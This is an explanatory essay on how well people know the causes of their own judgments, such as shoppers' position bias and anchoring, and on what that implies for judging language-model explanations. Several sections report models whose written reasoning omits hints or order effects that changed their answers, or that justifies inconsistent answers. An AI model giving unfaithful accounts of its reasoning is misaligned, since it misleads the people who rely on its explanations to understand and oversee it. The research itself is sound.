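# How well people know the causes of their own judgments, and what that implies for judging the explanations of language models

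## What it means to report the cause of a judgment

A causal self-report is a person's statement of what led them to a judgment or choice, such as why they liked a film or why one job candidate seemed better than another. Psychologists have long checked such statements against experiments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people mostly work out the causes of their judgments by asking what would be plausible, and are right when the plausible answer happens to be true.

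Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also produce explanations. Many write out reasoning before they answer, and a reader can easily take that text for a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on such reasoning and estimated that about a fifth relied on it as a true account of the model's computation. By then, experiments on models had already found failures much like the human ones.

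People usually ask for a causal self-report with a question like "why did you pick that one?" They may want to know what the chooser was thinking, what would justify the choice whoever made it, or what produced the choice, including things the chooser never thought about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour the action and which guide the agent in acting. Both kinds may leave out some of what caused the action.

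What someone was thinking when making a judgment, what justifies the judgment and what caused it can all differ. In an invented example from the philosopher Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Professor Moody believes that he grades essays purely on merit, but his moods affect the grades. On a bad day he finds a reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian, and on a better day he might have found it imaginative. If he tells a student that the grade was low because the reference was pedestrian, he truthfully reports what he was thinking. Whether the reference justifies the grade depends on the essay. His mood was a large part of the cause, though he would deny it. Sandis holds that the mood explains why the reference struck Moody as a reason but is not his "real reason", and he accuses Nisbett and Wilson of confusing people's reasons with what explains why those reasons strike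 them as reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that researchers have tested whether people can introspect the causes of a mental process, when the proper target of introspection is the process itself.

An experimenter who wants the cause of a judgment but asks only "why?" may score a correct answer to a different question as an error. This objection is much weaker when the experimenter then asks whether a named factor had any effect, as Nisbett and Wilson did in several of their studies, because a "no" to that question is an answer about causes.

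### Access, confabulation and faithfulness

Introspective access is knowledge of one's own mental processes that does not rest solely on inferences an outsider could make. Someone who looks at their empty plate and says "I must have been hungry" has not shown introspective access, because anyone at the table could have inferred the same thing. Confabulation is giving a sincere explanation without realizing that it is false or ungrounded. Its sincerity distinguishes it from lying, and a confabulated explanation can still be true by luck.

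Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people confabulate instead of saying "I don't know" because they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably, by citing the reasons that moved them. That would fit a contrast Nisbett and Wilson noticed. People who have just recalled their mother's maiden name cannot say how they did it ("it just came to me"), yet they answer fluently when asked why they like somebody. People expect one another to have reasons for liking someone, but not for remembering a name.

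For language models, the central terms are chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, and faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. Each step must be causally relevant, which it is not if its opposite would have led to the same answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. The reasoning must be complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause, though not every internal operation. And it should be sound, meaning correct by the standards of good reasoning. This last condition does not fit well with the others, since a model that reasons badly and reports its bad reasoning accurately would seem to be faithful. Barez and colleagues partly concede this by saying that soundness is not strictly required, but they still list it among conditions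 that are jointly necessary.

Their example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt also contains a line that falsely gives the sum of the sides as 32, a model may apply Pythagoras' theorem correctly, copy the 32 at the last step, and never mention where it came from. Most of the written steps are then correct, but they did not cause the model to answer 32.

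Other researchers define faithfulness differently. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written text, and unfaithful when the prompt affects the answer directly. Under this definition, a chain of thought could in principle be faithful without mentioning a hint, if the hint influenced the answer through the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave divergent results on the same data. A reported percentage of "faithful" explanations therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

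An explanation can fail by leaving out a true cause or by stating a false one. If Moody's mood influenced his judgment, "the reference was pedestrian" leaves out a cause, while "my mood had nothing to do with it" is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that much of the research on models has confused the two failures. A model's computation is spread over many components working at once, so any explanation in sentences must leave some of it out, and it can be incomplete without being false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) also distinguishes fabricated justifications from omissions, and adds arguments that emphasize the considerations on one side and downplay the rest.

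Barez and colleagues draw a similar line between explanations that assert a process the model did not use and explanations that are "lossy, not false". Some cases are hard to classify. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59, and found that it combined something like a lookup table with rough addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Barez and colleagues call this explanation lossy, but one could equally call it false, because it describes one procedure in place of another.

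The distinction matters less to a reader who wants to predict behaviour. If a hint changed the answer and the explanation omits it, the reader will wrongly expect the same answer without the hint, even if the rest of the explanation is true.

### Finding a cause that nobody named

To show that a judgment was influenced by something the person does not mention, an experimenter needs evidence other than the person's word. The experimenter varies one cue, meaning any feature added or changed to see whether it alters the judgment, and holds everything else fixed. If two randomly formed groups see versions that differ only in the cue, and their answers differ reliably, the cue made a difference. The experimenter then asks people to explain their answers and checks whether they verbalize the cue, meaning they mention it as something that affected their answer. Sher and Winkielman (2014) describe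 this design as a search for a mismatch between cognition and metacognition, in which researchers measure what information is at work, measure what people say about it, and infer unawareness from the gap.

With people, the design can show a difference between group averages, but not which individuals the cue affected. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, participants took electric shocks of rising strength. Some first swallowed a dummy pill after being told it would cause palpitations and tremor. They tolerated four times as much current, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms, but only 3 of 12 reported having made that connection. A commenter on *The limits of introspection*, a LessWrong essay by Yvain, pointed out that perhaps only those three had been affected and they alone produced the difference between the groups, in which case everybody reported correctly.

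In a study of word association, Nisbett and Wilson compared how many people reported being influenced by a cue with an estimate of how many were. Students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, where the target answer was Tide. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. If 20 of 100 cued students and 10 of 100 uncued students say Tide, then about ten of the cued students said it because of the cue, though nobody can tell which ten. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by this estimate of the number influenced. If people reported accurately, the ratio would be near 100%. Across eight target words, it ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported the influence, and for others far more people reported one than could have been influenced.

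The cause of a judgment is easier to establish with models, because an experimenter can put the same question to the same model twice. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, the model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The experimenter then runs the question again with a hint saying that a Stanford professor favours an option, picked at random from those the model did not choose. Only the questions on which the model switches to the professor's option are counted. Zaman and Srivastava turned off the model's random sampling in the basic test, so that a switch could not be due to chance. A second model then reads each chain of thought and judges whether it mentions the hint. The experimenter therefore knows what caused each individual answer, which is seldom possible in studies of people.

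Even so, the method doesn't show that the cause it identifies was the only or main one. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their cues may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so participants who named another factor may have been right that it mattered more.

### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

Their paper makes three claims. First, people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected their judgment, and sometimes they do not know that the stimulus was there or that their own response had changed. Second, when people do give a report, they may be applying a theory about what sort of thing causes what sort of response, rather than consulting any memory of the process. Third, when a report is correct, it is because the theory happened to fit the case, not because the person observed anything.

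The second and third claims make up the plausible-cause account. Nisbett and Wilson illustrate it with someone who is asked why he enjoyed a party and says that he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked his private knowledge to confirm that nobody he strongly disliked was there. Some of the theories people use in this way are explicit rules of their culture ("I stopped because the light changed"), and others are patterns they believe they have noticed in themselves. When they have nothing else to go on, people may rely on a resemblance in meaning between cause and effect.

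The account predicts that people's reports will be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and no other plausible factor that had no effect competes with it. If a stranger has just punched a man, the man will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. Reports should be wrong when the real cause seems too trivial or too unrelated to the thing being judged to matter. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be particularly blind to what they called the "mechanics of judgment": the order in which items appear, an item's position in a row, contrast with the item before, and many effects of anchors, which are numbers that pull a later estimate toward them. People don't say they liked a garment because of its place on a table, since it seems absurd that this could affect how good it looks. Nisbett and Wilson also expected more errors when people report long after the judgment,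 and when a small cause has a large effect. Insomniacs whom Nisbett and another colleague had interviewed for an earlier study, for example, blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular hours.

Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person has private knowledge of their own history, sensations and focus of attention, and knows their own emotions and plans better than an observer does. They call this access to content, and deny only that people have access to process. The two are hard to distinguish in practice, because a person who reports the intermediate results of their thinking will naturally feel that they are reporting the thinking itself.

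Nisbett and Wilson thought accuracy alone was too weak a test of whether people have access to the process behind a judgment, since someone with a good theory of what causes such judgments could also report accurately. They proposed that a report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the stimulus and the response. A comparison group of such observers is called an observer control. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows of judgments about a job applicant, observers' guesses closely matched participants' reports.

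Comparing participants' explanations with observers' is a good test of introspective access, but it isn't conclusive. If both are right, they may have reached the answer in different ways, so a tie leaves introspective access unproven without ruling it out. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence that both are guessing. By Nisbett and Wilson's own account, even a participant who is more accurate than the observer may not have access to the process behind the judgment. A man who knows that he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers has an advantage over an observer, but only because he knows what he feels, which is mental content rather than process.

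They also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about which stimuli would matter turned out no better than the participants'. They did not rule out that people could sometimes be accurate, for instance if someone interrupted them during a judgment and told them to attend to the process. Their evidence came from questions asked seconds or minutes after the event.

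### What a test of awareness has to get right

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, the psychologists Newell and Shanks (2014) found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in the research they reviewed, and argued that poor measurement explained much of the apparent influence. They set four requirements for any measure of awareness.

To be a reliable measure, a report should not be affected by things that do not affect the judgment. The obvious danger is the wish to look sensible. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people who deny that an item's position swayed them may suspect that it did and not want to look silly. For a model, the measure also depends on the judge that decides whether a chain of thought mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge by hand. Only 36% of the explanations it flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and it caught only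 31% of the explanations that did. Their conclusions held when they repeated two of their main analyses on explanations that contained no hint words, but a published rate of "admitted hints" deserves some suspicion until one knows how accurate the judge was.

The relevance criterion requires a question to be about information the person actually used. Newell and Shanks give the example of a diner who orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, a belief she got from something her mother said long ago. She may have forgotten the remark, but she still knows why she ordered spinach. Her belief is the proximal cause of the choice and the remark is a distal one, so it would be odd to call the choice unconscious. They raise the same objection to the famous study in which shoppers favoured the right-most stockings. The criterion also matters for studies that ask people how heavily they weighted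 each piece of information, because someone who judged by resemblance to past cases used no weights and has none to report.

This is the most contestable of the four. Applied strictly, it would excuse Professor Moody, whose mood affected the grade only through his honest opinion of the essay. That may be fair to Moody, but a student deciding whether to ask for a second marking needs to know about the mood. Someone who reads a model's reasoning to learn whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint is in the same position as the student.

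A measure should also be immediate, taken during the judgment or as soon as possible afterwards. Most of the human evidence comes from retrospective reports, and people may have forgotten what influenced them by the time they give these. Think-aloud reports, spoken during a task, largely avoid this problem. A chain of thought does too, because the model produces it before the answer and while the hint is still in the prompt, so forgetting is unlikely to explain why a model omits the hint.

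The remaining requirement is sensitivity, which means that the questioning should give people the best chance of retrieving what they know. In the word-association study, students almost never mentioned the word pairs when asked an open question about their answers, but when asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. The usual hint test on a model counts only what the model mentions unprompted, so its results should be compared with people's answers to the open question. Direct questions can also put the idea into someone's head. In older experiments on learning, an experimenter murmured approval whenever a participant used a certain kind of word, such as a plural noun, and participants came to use more of them. Early investigators reported that participants had no idea why. Later investigators questioned participants at length and found that everyone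 who had learned could name the connection, but critics replied that participants had got the idea from the questioning.

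## The position of an item in a row

Nisbett and Wilson ran two studies in shops, disguised as consumer surveys. In one, 378 passersby compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. An interviewer asked each person which item was the best quality and then why they had chosen it.

In both studies people chose the right-most article far more often than the others, and they preferred the right-most stockings to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining a choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance". They seemed to think that they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

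Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to manipulate the smell of the garments. They had no firm explanation, but guessed that people carried over a habit of "shopping around", holding off on the garments they saw early, on the left, in favour of those they saw later.

### Later studies of position

Other researchers have often found that position affects choice, but they disagree about which position people favor. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) reports a series of experiments that found the right-hand preference in only one spatial arrangement. People could predict the preference correctly with enough help imagining the situation, which suggests that they can think of position as a cause.

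Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, review several more attempts. One team got the right-side bias with athletic socks, but only when passersby were short of time. Another researcher found that supermarket shoppers in southern California favoured the middle. When a product filled three rows of a shelf, they took 52% of the items from the middle row. Nakajima and colleagues repeated the supermarket study in Japan and found a mild bias to the right. When a product filled four rows, shoppers took 29% of the items from the right-most row and 21% from the left-most.

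Carney and Banaji found that people choosing quickly between sweets or packs of gum tended to prefer the first option. Bar-Hillel's review *Location, Location, Location* (2011) concludes that the middle item has the advantage most often, but that studies have also found advantages for the first item, the last, or both.

Ease of reach comes close to explaining the effect of position in one experiment. Nakajima and two colleagues wrapped a blood-pressure cuff around one of each participant's arms, supposedly for monitoring, which led people to take items off the shelves with the other hand. Each shelf held four identical objects. People using their right hand took the right-most object 62% of the time, and people using their left hand took the left-most 63% of the time. The participants thought the study was about how their choice of merchandise related to their physical and mental state. Reach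 may not explain the choice of stockings, however, and *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* disputes that it accounts for the preference for middle items.

### How many of the denials were false?

A four-to-one preference could arise without position swaying nearly everyone. Wilson and Nisbett published a fuller report in 1978, from which Nakajima and colleagues quote the share of shoppers who chose each pair of stockings. The head counts below are those shares multiplied by 52, the number of shoppers.

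| Position | Share | Shoppers | Compared with an even split of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-most | 12% | 6 | 7 fewer |
| Second | 17% | 9 | 4 fewer |
| Third | 31% | 16 | 3 more |
| Right-most | 40% | 21 | 8 more |

If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. The right-most pair was chosen by 21, eight more than that, so perhaps only eight of them chose it because of its position. The third pair was chosen by three more than expected, so position need only have changed the choices of 11 shoppers in total. The other 41 could have truthfully denied that position influenced them.

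Eleven is a minimum. It assumes that the choices would have split evenly if position had no effect, and that position moved some people's choices to the right and nobody's to the left. If position led some shoppers to favour the left or the middle, as people did in other studies, the opposing effects would partly cancel out and position would have changed more than 11 choices.

The figure also leaves out anyone who chose by position but would have chosen the same pair by chance. If the shoppers unaffected by position spread evenly over the four pairs, there were at most 24 of them, since only six people chose the left-most pair. Position would then have influenced at least 28 shoppers, including at least 15 of the 21 who chose the right-most pair. If position slightly shifted everyone's odds, all 52 would have been wrong to deny any effect. The shares in the table fit all of these possibilities.

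The stockings were identical, so a shopper who said she chose a pair for its better quality was wrong about the stockings, even if she was right that position had not influenced her.

### Objections to the study

The shoppers may have been too embarrassed to mention position. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the features of a study that suggest to participants how they should respond. The interviewer had asked which article was the best quality, implying that one of them was. "Because it was on the right" would have been an odd answer, and close to admitting that they had not done the task. Their failure to mention position is therefore weak evidence that they were unaware of its influence.

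The denials are harder to dismiss. Embarrassment could explain them only if nearly all the shoppers suspected that position had swayed them and kept quiet about it. That seems unlikely, since even the psychologists running the study had been working on smell and discovered the effect of position by accident.

Newell and Shanks think the direct question was about the wrong thing. Following Smith and Miller (1978), they suggest that position only determined the order in which people looked at the stockings. Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that this order was left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the one before. If the stockings are identical, she will end up with the right-most pair, and she can correctly say that she chose by quality and not by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes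 the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

If everyone had followed this rule strictly, all 52 would have chosen the right-most pair. A looser version fits better. Suppose each shopper compares every new pair with her favourite so far, sees no real difference, and switches half the time. Shoppers would then choose the right-most pair 50% of the time, the third 25%, and the other two 12.5% each. These figures are not far from the reported 40%, 31%, 17% and 12%, given that there were only 52 shoppers. So viewing order could produce roughly the observed pattern without anyone paying attention to position.

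A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review raises the question of why nobody reported comparing the stockings in sequence. Newell and Shanks would reply that nobody asked the shoppers. In their view, Nisbett and Wilson needed to find people who denied making such comparisons to show an unconscious influence. That is a fair point about unconsciousness, but it is weaker support for the idea that the shoppers knew what their choice depended on. A shopper who attributes her choice to quality will expect that she would have picked the same pair had it been at the other end of the table, but she is probably wrong if viewing order decided her choice.

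The commentary's own explanation is that the stockings were identical, so people had no real reason for their choice that introspection could find. It calls asking for one "a virtual invitation to confabulation" and compares judging introspection by the result to judging colour vision in dim light. This seems right about the stockings, and it should discourage generalizing from them to choices that people make for good reasons. It applies less well to the nightgowns, because people had real differences between them to cite and the nightgown on the right still did better than it should have.

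*Telling Just What We Know*, published in *Philosophy* in December 2025, takes the stocking study as its main case. It objects that introspection is properly about the decision process, not its psychological causes, and argues that sceptics mistake other mechanisms, such as reasoning and retrospection, for introspection. The shoppers answered only after choosing, so they may have been reconstructing the decision. If the article is right, the study provides little evidence about whether people can observe themselves deciding. It can still provide evidence about causal self-reports, because the interviewer asked about a cause and people answered.

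### Order effects in language models

The language model study most similar to the shop studies used a mock online store. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI shopping agents choose one of eight products laid out in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each kind of product, shuffling the positions at random and varying prices, ratings and promotional tags, to estimate the effect of each separately. All three models they tested favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the columns on the right.

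These effects were large. For eight otherwise identical products, the estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that it would choose the one at the top left about 37% of the time and the one at the bottom right about 4%. The agents were instructed to explain, before choosing, what factors influenced their decision. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. The preferences were also unstable, as they are in people. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row.

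Order also affects models that judge which of two answers is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes after reading arguments from both sides. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

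Some tests have found hardly any effect of position. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, each preceded by three examples in which the right answer was always option B. When B was wrong on the test question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned position, but leaving it out was mostly accurate because it had so little influence. A low rate of mentioning a cue counts against an explanation only where the cue changed the answer.

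### Whether the reasoning mentions order

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compares a model's answers to pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of two items, such as "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" One correct answer must be yes and the other no. Models sometimes answered no to both and changed their arguments to justify it. Each chain of thought could look sensible alone, and the leaning towards "no" appeared in neither. Swapping the items also reverses the correct answer, so this is not purely an effect of order. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the model recalling different facts each time, in which case the reasoning might accurately describe an inconsistent process.

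In other cases the stated reasoning is true but omits the effect of order. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a piece of machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. Models often picked the sound version in one order but not in the other. For these cases, the researchers checked the explanation the model gave when it chose correctly. Among the more capable models, over 86% of these explanations identified the planted flaw. Such an explanation gives a good reason for the choice, but a reader who sees only that explanation would not guess that swapping the two versions would have reversed the verdict.

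Asking a model to reason before it answers does not reliably remove the effect. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated position bias grew in all four small models tested when they reasoned first, and in one it also changed direction. One explanation in the paper is that the written reasoning rationalizes the bias.

### Testing a single decision

Rerunning a prompt, as in the hint test, can also show whether the order of the answers changed a particular verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls it a position flip when a judge picks answer A in one order and answer B in the other.

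An interviewer can't cleanly test the same shopper on two arrangements of the stockings, because the shopper would remember her first choice and might repeat it for consistency, or change it because she had guessed the purpose of the study. Studies of people therefore compare groups, and Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, mocked the conclusions that psychologists draw from them. Nihm's satirical advice for proving that people lack self-insight is to deceive them, show each person only one version, and ask them to name what the experimenter varied. The same criticism applies to studies of models, because the experimenter sees both runs, but the model explaining its verdict has seen only one order and, like the shopper, has no other order to compare it with.

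Group figures can stay stable while individual answers change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test in which a model could either answer a question or choose an "unknown" option. The researchers asked every question three times, rotating the options. Using a single fixed order would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between an answer and "unknown" when only the position of the options changed. Most of these switches cancelled out in the overall rate, as opposing effects of position might have done among the shoppers. Shuffling the options on *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, changed models' accuracy by just 0.33 points, but this doesn't show that the individual answers were stable.

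When the order of two answers is swapped, how often the verdict flips depends partly on how the experimenter reads it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, looked at 924 pairs of answers on which a judge did not begin its response with a verdict. The verdict flipped on 89.7% of the pairs when they forced it from the first word anyway, and on 47.5% when they let the judge finish writing.

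An experimenter can remove a hint from a prompt but must present two answers in some order, so there is no neutral version to compare with. If the model's verdict changes when the answers are swapped, the verdict depended on order, but the change does not show which answer the model would have preferred if order had no effect.

A model's internal activity can help predict whether its verdict will flip when the order is swapped. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, researchers trained a simple statistical predictor on the activity of four judge models just before each gave its verdict in the original order. It predicted flips better than the other information available from that first run, including the judge's own choice. The activity therefore contained some information about the verdict's sensitivity to order before the model answered, but the model may not be able to report what researchers can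 detect.

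## Arbitrary numbers that pull estimates

A number that somebody has just told you to write down can act as an anchor, pulling an unrelated estimate toward itself. This can happen even though the number is much harder to overlook than an item's position in a row, which a shopper can easily miss.

In a classic demonstration from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for the percentage itself. As *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) recounts, people who saw 65 guessed 45%, and people who saw 10 guessed 25%. The spin carried no information about the United Nations, so the number alone must have produced the 20-point gap.

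The experimenters did not ask people whether they thought the wheel had influenced them. Lewinson and Katz (2020) observe in *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring* that most later anchoring researchers have not asked either.

### What people say about the anchor

Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky ran an early study that asked people how much a piece of information had influenced their estimates. They never published it separately, but Nisbett and Wilson describe it briefly. Sixty psychology students guessed how University of Michigan students had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some of them first learned what one "randomly chosen" participant had done. This information had a huge effect on guesses about some of the experiments and none on others, but those students reported relying on it moderately in every case.

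One person's behaviour is weak evidence about the average, so this anchor was not arbitrary. Moderate reliance on it would be sensible, and someone working from a theory of how people make such guesses would probably report that. The students didn't deny the influence, but they failed to tell the cases where it was large from the cases where it was absent. However, there were only 60 students spread over several conditions, so small differences in their reports could have gone unnoticed.

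Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, used numbers with no bearing on the question. In their largest study, most of the 549 students copied an "ID number" between 1928 and 1935 from a sticky note. They then checked something about it, such as the colour of the ink or whether it was greater than 100, and estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. The more attention the check required, the higher the estimates were. Afterwards the students rated the number's effect on their answer on a nine-point scale, and 79% chose the midpoint, "had no effect". Those students' estimates still averaged 322, compared with 221 among students who had received no number.

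Some of the denials may still have been true. If 6% of the deniers had answered with roughly their ID number and the rest had ignored it, the average would have been about the same. But Wilson and colleagues ran their test on the logarithms of the estimates, which greatly reduces the weight of a few very high answers, and the difference was still significant. The comparison may even understate the effect. Students who gave higher estimates tended to report more influence, so leaving out those who admitted an influence probably removed some of the most strongly anchored students, while the control group lost nobody this way.

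The ratings also changed when the effect apparently did not. In a smaller study, Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two for the most accurate answer, either to the question about physicians or to one about varieties of rice. Students thought the anchor had influenced them less than it influenced others when the prize depended on the physicians question, and more when it depended on the rice question. The prize made no detectable difference to the anchoring. This counts against the ratings as a measure of awareness by Newell and Shanks's reliability criterion, although only 22 students in the study received an anchor. Widespread denial is not inevitable either, since only five of those 22 said the anchor had no effect on them.

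### Warning people

If people could observe an anchor affecting their estimates, a warning should help them discount it. Wilson and colleagues gave students seven versions of a warning that differed in content and timing. None removed the effect, since every group that received an anchor gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, which averaged 219.

The warnings did change the answers somewhat. Three groups learned, before comparing their number with the number of physicians, that large numbers push estimates up. Their averages ranged from 487 to 539. Another group read, falsely, that large numbers push estimates down, and averaged 641. So the students seem to have corrected in whichever direction the warning implied. Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that people can know the direction of a bias without knowing its size, so they don't know how far to adjust. The type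 of warning affected how much students thought the anchor influenced other people, but not how much they thought it had influenced themselves.

Wilson and colleagues cite a suggestion by Chapman and Johnson that people search their memory for reasons why the true answer might be close to the anchor. Someone considering 1,930 physicians might think of the large local hospital, while someone considering 60 might think of how small the town is. Either could then deny the anchor's influence in good faith and give that fact as the reason for their estimate, much as Professor Moody honestly cites the pedestrian reference.

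### Evidence that people know something

Lewinson and Katz got a different result in a randomized trial. Online, 385 people read about Steve, who has chronic leg pain after a car crash, and rated his pain from 0 to 10. Before rating it, one group spun a virtual wheel that always stopped at 8, and another spun one that always stopped at 2. A third group spun a wheel of letters, and a fourth spun nothing. The median rating was 8 after the high number, 6 after the low number, and 7 in both control groups.

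Of the people who had spun an 8, 35% said the number had influenced their rating, compared with 20% of those who had spun a 2. Among people who reported an influence, ratings differed clearly between the groups (p = .003; chance alone would produce differences at least this large about three times in a thousand). Among those who denied any influence, the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = .07). Lewinson and Katz had predicted no difference between people who reported an influence and those who denied it, but they concluded that anchoring had occurred only in those who believed it had.

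This conclusion is too strong. A p-value of .07 is not evidence that the wheel had no effect on the deniers. The effect was probably smaller in them, though, because they outnumbered the others by about three to one and still showed a weaker result.

Even a real difference between people who reported an influence and people who didn't would not show that people were aware of the wheel's influence, because they answered the question about influence after seeing their own ratings. Suppose someone who would have rated Steve's pain at 8 anyway spins an 8, notices the match, and concludes that the wheel influenced them. Someone who spins a 2 and happens to give a low rating may draw the same conclusion. Ratings among the people who reported an influence would then differ between the two wheels even if neither wheel had affected anyone's rating, and the difference among the remaining people would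 shrink. Some people did report an influence on thin grounds, since 17 of the 102 who had spun a letter said that it had influenced their rating.

In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) also found some awareness across a broader set of biases. In two studies, 727 people did a series of tasks, each designed to induce one of 11 classic biases, including anchoring, and then reported whether and how they thought each bias had influenced them. Across tasks, their reports correlated with the actual influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many participants were almost perfectly aware. The results come from a conference abstract, which gives no separate figure for anchoring. It also mentions no comparison with outside observers, so it is unclear how much of the correlation an outsider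 with a good theory of biases could have matched.

One member of that team has since reported similar findings for perception. In the conference talk *Introspecting visual biases*, Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026) described people successfully introspecting three classic perceptual biases, which researchers widely assume people cannot introspect.

### Underreporting and sensitivity

The denials that Wilson and colleagues recorded are compatible with the correlations that Morris and colleagues found. On average, a group can report far less influence than there was, while members who were influenced more still tend to report more. The invented figures below show how far an anchor raised five people's estimates, and two sets of reports they might give.

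| Person | Actual increase | Low but sensitive reports | Reports that are right only on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| D | 150 | 30 | 100 |
| E | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 100 | 20 | 100 |

The low reports understate the influence by four fifths, but their correlation with the true influence is 1, so they rank the five people correctly. The reports in the last column have the right average but are useless for telling A from E. Reports from the students in the study by Borgida and colleagues resembled those in the last column, showing the same reliance on the anchor whether or not it had affected their estimates.

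Yes-or-no questions can produce the first pattern too. If people say yes only when they sense a large influence, most of those affected will say no. A yes will still be a good sign that the person was strongly affected, but a no will be much weaker evidence that the person was unaffected.

The correlations that Morris and colleagues found suggest that people have a real but limited sense of how much a bias influenced them. Squaring the correlations shows that people's reports account for between 9% and 20% of the variation in influence. The true share could be higher, because errors in measuring influence would lower the correlations.

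In their largest study, Wilson and colleagues found a correlation of .30 between the influence people reported and their estimates. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity because it doesn't measure how far the anchor had moved each estimate. A student who guessed 1,500 physicians could have noticed that the guess was close to the number on the sticky note and inferred that the number had influenced it, and an observer could have made the same inference. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. To rule it out, a researcher would need to know what the same student would have guessed without the anchor.

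### Anchoring in language models

Anchors also pull the estimates of language models. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, management scenarios with and without an anchor and had them answer on a numbered scale. Every model's answers shifted toward the anchor. The average shift was 16% of the length of the scale, and the averages for individual models ranged from 11% to 20%.

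Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models on factual questions. Each anchor was either one and a half times the true answer or two thirds of it, and the prompt described it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. Jhang's index of anchoring is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if estimates move in full proportion to the anchors. The small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, so its estimates were typically more than twice as high after the high anchor as after the low one. A larger open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.04, a difference of about 3%. The effects on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. The same formula gives about 0.31 for people in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, although the questions differed and the anchors on the wheel were much further apart.

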